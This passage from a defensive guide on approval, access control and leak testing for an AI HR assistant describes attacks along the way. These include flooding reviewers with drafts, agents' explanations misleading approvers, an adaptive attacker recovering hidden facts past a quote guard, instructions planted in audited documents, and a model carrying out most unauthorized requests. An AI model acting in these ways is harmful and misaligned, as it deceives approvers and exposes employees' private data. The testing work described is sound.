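Approval works only if people read what they approve. Li and colleagues, citing Anthropic, write that users accept the vast majority of permission requests, which suggests that many approvals become routine. Zhu and Wang describe how an attacker can flood reviewers with plausible drafts until they stop checking carefully, and recommend limiting how many drafts an agent may create. Sotiropoulos and colleagues add that agents' confident explanations have misled people into approving harmful actions.

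Better access rules don't necessarily reduce interruptions. In a test with 176 invented tasks, Zhu and Wang's gateway sent 57 per cent of legitimate tasks to a reviewer when it used only the ordinary access policy. With certificates the researchers wrote themselves, 43 per cent went to a reviewer and another 14 per cent required a clarifying question, so the total interrupted was still 57 per cent.

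A company can require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Code should copy the recipient, amount and data from the tool call into the approval request. A summary such as "pay childcare bill" would look the same to Mara whichever account the money was going to.

Many companies now require human approval for fewer AI actions. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said they let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier, and 49 per cent said they could see and audit everything an agent does. Only a quarter said that explicitly defining what an agent may do was one of their two main controls. Zorz quotes an executive at Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections between systems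 and so benefits from concern about agents' access.

In another survey, of 202 IT and security leaders, 94 per cent were confident that their agents had only the access they needed, but only 33 per cent had done the work to ensure it, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026). The research firm Enterprise Management Associates ran the survey for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents.

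### What can change after the approval

Suppose Mara's manager, Ines, approves a bonus payment at 10:00, and the payroll system makes it at 10:30. In between, the model might change the amount, someone might cancel the bonus, or Ines might lose the right to approve it. Any of these changes could turn a correct approval into a wrong payment, and each needs a different check.

| What happens between 10:00 and 10:30 | Check that catches it |
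|---|---|
| The model changes the recipient or amount | Compare the call with the one Ines approved |
| Someone cancels the bonus | Compare the current record with the one Ines saw |
| Ines loses the right to approve bonuses | Check her rights again before paying |
| Two agents try to use the same approval | Allow only one use, and reserve it during the check |

For the first check, Dong and colleagues store a hash of the complete call with the approval. If any argument changes, the hash no longer matches and the approval is void. The hash doesn't change if Ines loses her rights, so the payroll system also has to look those up again. Zhu and Wang's gateway also lets an administrator revoke a certificate before it expires, and can check whether the affected record has changed.

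The last check matters when several agents work at once. Two agents can each see that one payment is allowed and then both pay, even though each followed the rule as it stood when it checked. ToolFence prevents this by checking the permission and reserving its use in a single step, so the second agent finds no uses left. If the connection fails during a payment, ToolFence keeps the use reserved until someone finds out whether the money was sent.

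## How can an operator test whether the checks work?

A tester who grades only answers could pass an assistant that had loaded Omar's payslip for Mara, because a forbidden document can be in the context without showing up in the answer.

Liu therefore captures the exact context as the orchestrator sends it, before the model replies, and counts the forbidden items in it. A tester who rebuilds the context later from the search results could miss text that came from the conversation history or a cache. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* applies the count to every attempt to call a model, so if a call fails, a retry or a switch to a backup model is treated as a new context with its own count.

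The same paper shows that a tester who checks only the answers can miss nearly all of the exposure. Its comparison system searched memory without checking audiences and put a total of 220,385 forbidden items into 82 per cent of its contexts. Of 9,984 answers, AI judges found 7 that gave another person's fact in place of the right one, though they didn't look for other kinds of disclosure.

Answers and actions still need their own scores, since the assistant can send a permitted document to the wrong person. Scoring answers automatically is hard. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, a program that looked for exact facts detected only 52 per cent of the responses in which human readers found protected content. People should therefore read a sample of the answers.

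Operators also need to keep the scores for authorized and unauthorized requests separate. In the tests by Siu and colleagues, Grok 4.20 completed 79 per cent of authorized requests but refused only 32 per cent of unauthorized ones. Averaging the two gives about 56 per cent, which hides that the model carried out most of the requests it should have refused. It handled both requests in a pair correctly in only 17 per cent of cases.

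### What published tests cover

Liu and colleagues searched the literature up to July 2026 and found 118 studies that tested a defense for RAG. In 26 of them, the main measure was whether the system kept restricted documents from being found or used, and 96 per cent of those 26 reported an improvement.

Only 11 of the 118 studies let the attacker adapt each query to the previous replies. In 51 the attacker had a single query, in 31 a fixed series, and in 25 no way to query the system. Only 16 studies modeled an attacker who is an authorized user, although that is the usual case for an HR assistant, where everyone who might see Omar's payslip has a company login. The survey also raised high concern about 72 studies because they reported results without any measure of uncertainty.

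A reported zero therefore often means only that the researchers' own fixed questions didn't get through. Follow-up questions add little against a check on identifiers and labels, because wording doesn't affect it. A filter based on wording is more exposed, because an attacker can learn from each reply what it blocks.

Liu and colleagues tested such a filter, a guard that removes from the answer any run of eight words that matches a protected document. They used 40 documents that users weren't allowed to quote, and wrote three questions about each that the attacker never saw. The attacker was a program that could send three queries and, after each one, see what the system released, refused or removed before choosing the next. With the guard on, no answer copied 20 tokens in a row. The table shows how many of the facts the attacker still recovered from a system using Qwen3-8B.

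| Defense | Queries | Hidden facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 60.0% |
| Guard | 1 | 3.3% |
| Guard | 2 | 5.0% |
| Guard | 3 | 48.3% |
| Guard and permission filter | 3 | 22.5% |

A test with one or two queries would have made the guard seem to work. The sample is small, and the 48.3 per cent figure has a 95 per cent interval of 36.7 to 60.8. Some of the recovered facts may have come from the model's training, since the attacker recovered 62.7 per cent of the facts in Wikipedia articles but only 24.4 per cent of those in scientific papers. If someone may use a document but not quote it, the permission filter isn't meant to stop them learning facts from it.

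### A test plan for Mara's assistant

The company can start by adding invented employees to a test copy of its HR system, so that a failed test doesn't expose anyone's real pay. In their test of a memory service, Margalit and colleagues gave each secret a unique marker and distinct text, so a program could recognize it wherever it appeared. An invented payslip could have a marker in its identifier and an unusual salary, such as $41,873. A tester can use the marker to confirm that the payslip entered the context, and the salary to trace it through a summary that drops the marker.

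The tester then sets up accounts with different rights and has them make the same requests. Zhao and Lin did something similar with paired worlds, which differ in the record that decides whether a request is authorized. The names in the plan below refer to test accounts.

| Test | What the tester does | The assistant passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Paired users | Mara and Omar each ask for both payslips | Each context contains only that user's payslip |
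| New viewer | Omar joins a thread in which Mara has discussed her pay | The next context leaves out her payslip |
| Direct lookup | Mara's account requests Omar's payslip by its identifier, without a search | The reply is the same as for an identifier that doesn't exist |
| Linked document | Mara asks about a policy that links to a restricted spreadsheet | The context contains the policy without the spreadsheet |
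| Cache | The HR director asks a question, then Mara asks the same one | Mara gets nothing that only the director may read |
| Revoked access | Ines removes Mara from the staffing plan during a conversation | The plan is gone from every context after the agreed delay |
| Missing label | The tester adds a document without permissions | It stays out, as a system that fails closed requires |
| Unknown viewers | The tester makes the channel's member list unavailable | Only public material enters the context |
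| Tools | The tester calls a hidden tool by name, then the payslip tool with Omar's number | Both calls fail |
| Legitimate request | Mara asks for her own payslip | The payslip enters the context and the answer is right |

The direct lookup test checks for the kind of fault that Margalit and colleagues found in their memory service. The tester should repeat the test for every other function that can load text into the context.

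*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five places to limit an agent: which tools it sees, whether the current step needs the tool, what arguments it sends, how much of the result it receives and what it passes to a second agent. The tool tests can cover each one. A payslip tool might pass the first three tests and still return a whole year's pay when Mara asked only about November.

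Legitimate requests catch overblocking, in which a check refuses people things they have a right to. Margalit and colleagues measure it with a second rate:

leak rate = leaks / requests the system should deny

miss rate = misses / requests the system should allow

An assistant that never returns anything leaks nothing, so a test should also measure the miss rate, which is the share of permitted material the assistant fails to return. In one search test, the service missed 4 of the 28 records it should have returned. With so few permitted requests, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 32 per cent, so a test needs plenty of them as well as forbidden ones. In Liu's comparison, a version that searched only one memory store leaked nothing in 79 scenarios but lost three of the permitted facts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring delays and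 the burden on users as well as wrong refusals.

Some misses are hard to notice because nobody knows which documents the search should have found. *Re:CAP* (2026) looks for missed documents by having a model write extra questions and running searches for those too. Each extra search must use the original user's permissions, or the audit could bring up documents that the user isn't allowed to read. The method also feeds the documents it finds to a model, so instructions planted in them could affect the audit.

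Before trusting a clean result, the tester should rerun the whole test with the check switched off in the test copy. When Arceo and Narsing did this, nearly all of their probes produced a leak, so they knew the probes could detect one. If the unprotected system doesn't leak either, the probes are too weak to test the check.

The tester can also break the check on purpose in small ways to see whether the tests catch the fault. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* used 71 faulty versions of its software, and the tests caught all of them. One version left a current viewer out of the comparison, another skipped the check on direct lookups, and another treated unknown viewers as if only the owner were present.

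### What zero leaks can show

If each query has a probability *p* of causing a leak, the chance that *n* independent queries all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The table applies the formula to tests that found no leak, as if their queries had been independent random samples of real use.

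| Queries without a leak | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8.0% | Margalit and colleagues' forbidden fetches after the repair |
| 79 | 3.7% | Liu's scenarios |
| 300 | 1.0% | Arceo and Narsing's probes |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Budigi and Sirigiri's single database |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | |

At a company whose employees ask 20,000 questions a day, a leak rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 60 leaks a day.

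Budigi and Sirigiri's comparison shows that such counts are weak evidence. The split design leaked twice, a measured rate of 0.2 per cent, but the upper bound for the single database is higher, at 0.3 per cent. If both designs had leaked equally often, two leaks would still have come from the same design half the time. The single database's design is a better reason to prefer it than these counts are.

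The bound also assumes that the queries are independent. Ten rewordings of Mara's question about leave pay may all test the same label, so they provide little more evidence than one query. The 200,000 clean contexts in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* came from 10,000 generated histories. Counting each history once gives a bound of 0.03 per cent, 20 times the bound from counting every context.

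The bound also covers only the kind of query in the sample. In one experiment, Margalit and colleagues ran 80 searches by agents from other fleets and found no leak. They put the upper limit on the leak rate at 4.6 per cent, using a slightly different formula. In another experiment on the same service, 72 of 164 searches (44 per cent) leaked.

### When the design says more than a sample

Liu's 79 scenarios produced no leaks, but on their own they are still consistent with a leak rate of up to 3.7 per cent. However, Liu's check only compares two sets of people, so it always gives the same result for the same sets. If a reviewer can show that the comparison is correct and that every path to the model uses it, the conclusion that the check prevents leaks also applies to questions nobody has tested.

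*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* sets out the conditions for that argument. The system has to identify the participants and record the sources correctly, and it has to run the check on every path from memory to the context. Tests are most useful when they try to break one of these conditions. Suppose one question in 10,000 opens an attachment through a path without a check. A random sample of 1,000 questions would miss the fault about 90 per cent of the time, but a programmer who listed every function that loads a document would have a good chance of finding it.

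Random sampling works well for checking whether the labels on real documents are right, which can't be checked from the design or with tests on invented documents. The company can draw 300 real HR files at random and have their owners confirm who should be able to open each one. If the permissions on all 300 are right, the share of HR files with wrong permissions is probably below 1 per cent. The company might want a larger sample of payslips, where even a few errors would be serious.

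A reviewer can infer much less about how a filter will behave if it relies on a model's judgment, because nobody can list in advance how it will respond to every wording. The operator has to test it on samples, include attackers who adapt, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

### What to log

Tests before launch can't cover everything, so an investigator may later need to find out why a document entered a context. *AGL-1* (2026) lists the minimum evidence for a search: the query, the identity of the user or agent, the access decision, the identifiers and versions of the sources, and the reason for allowing, denying or redacting each source.

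Take the staffing plan that Mara's assistant loaded at 10:30, after Ines had removed her from its access list at 09:00. A useful log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and attempt | 10:30:04, first attempt |
| User, agent and viewers | Mara, the HR assistant, no other viewers |
| Document | Staffing plan, version 12, found by search |
| Permissions used | Index label copied at 13:00 the previous day |
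| Policy | Version 8 |
| Decision and reason | Allowed because Mara is on the label |

The entry shows that the code followed the label and that the label was out of date. If the entry didn't include the time of the copy, the investigator might look for a bug in the search. For a shared channel, the log should also record how certain the system was about who was present. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* stores this certainty with every memory.

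Software can check such records automatically. *AuditKIT* (2026) includes seven checks that don't use a model, one of which determines whether a search stayed within the user's access rights. Each check returns a score or "unknown". An operator should treat "unknown" as a gap in the log, not a pass.

A log of every full context contains every payslip the assistant has loaded, and the technicians who read the log may have no right to see anyone's pay. Full copies are fine for tests with invented employees. For real conversations, the company can store document identifiers and versions instead, along with a hash of the context to check whether a later reconstruction matches. The context can be reconstructed only if the HR system keeps old versions of its files.

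Hashes in a log can also reveal the original data. Someone who finds the hash of a salary can hash every plausible salary until one matches. A hash that depends on a secret key prevents this, as long as the key isn't stored with the log.

A log can reveal sensitive information even without document text. Mara's name next to a question about maternity leave suggests that she is pregnant, and a refused request for "redundancy consultation" shows that the file exists. The log therefore needs its own access list and a deletion date, and the assistant's search must never index it.
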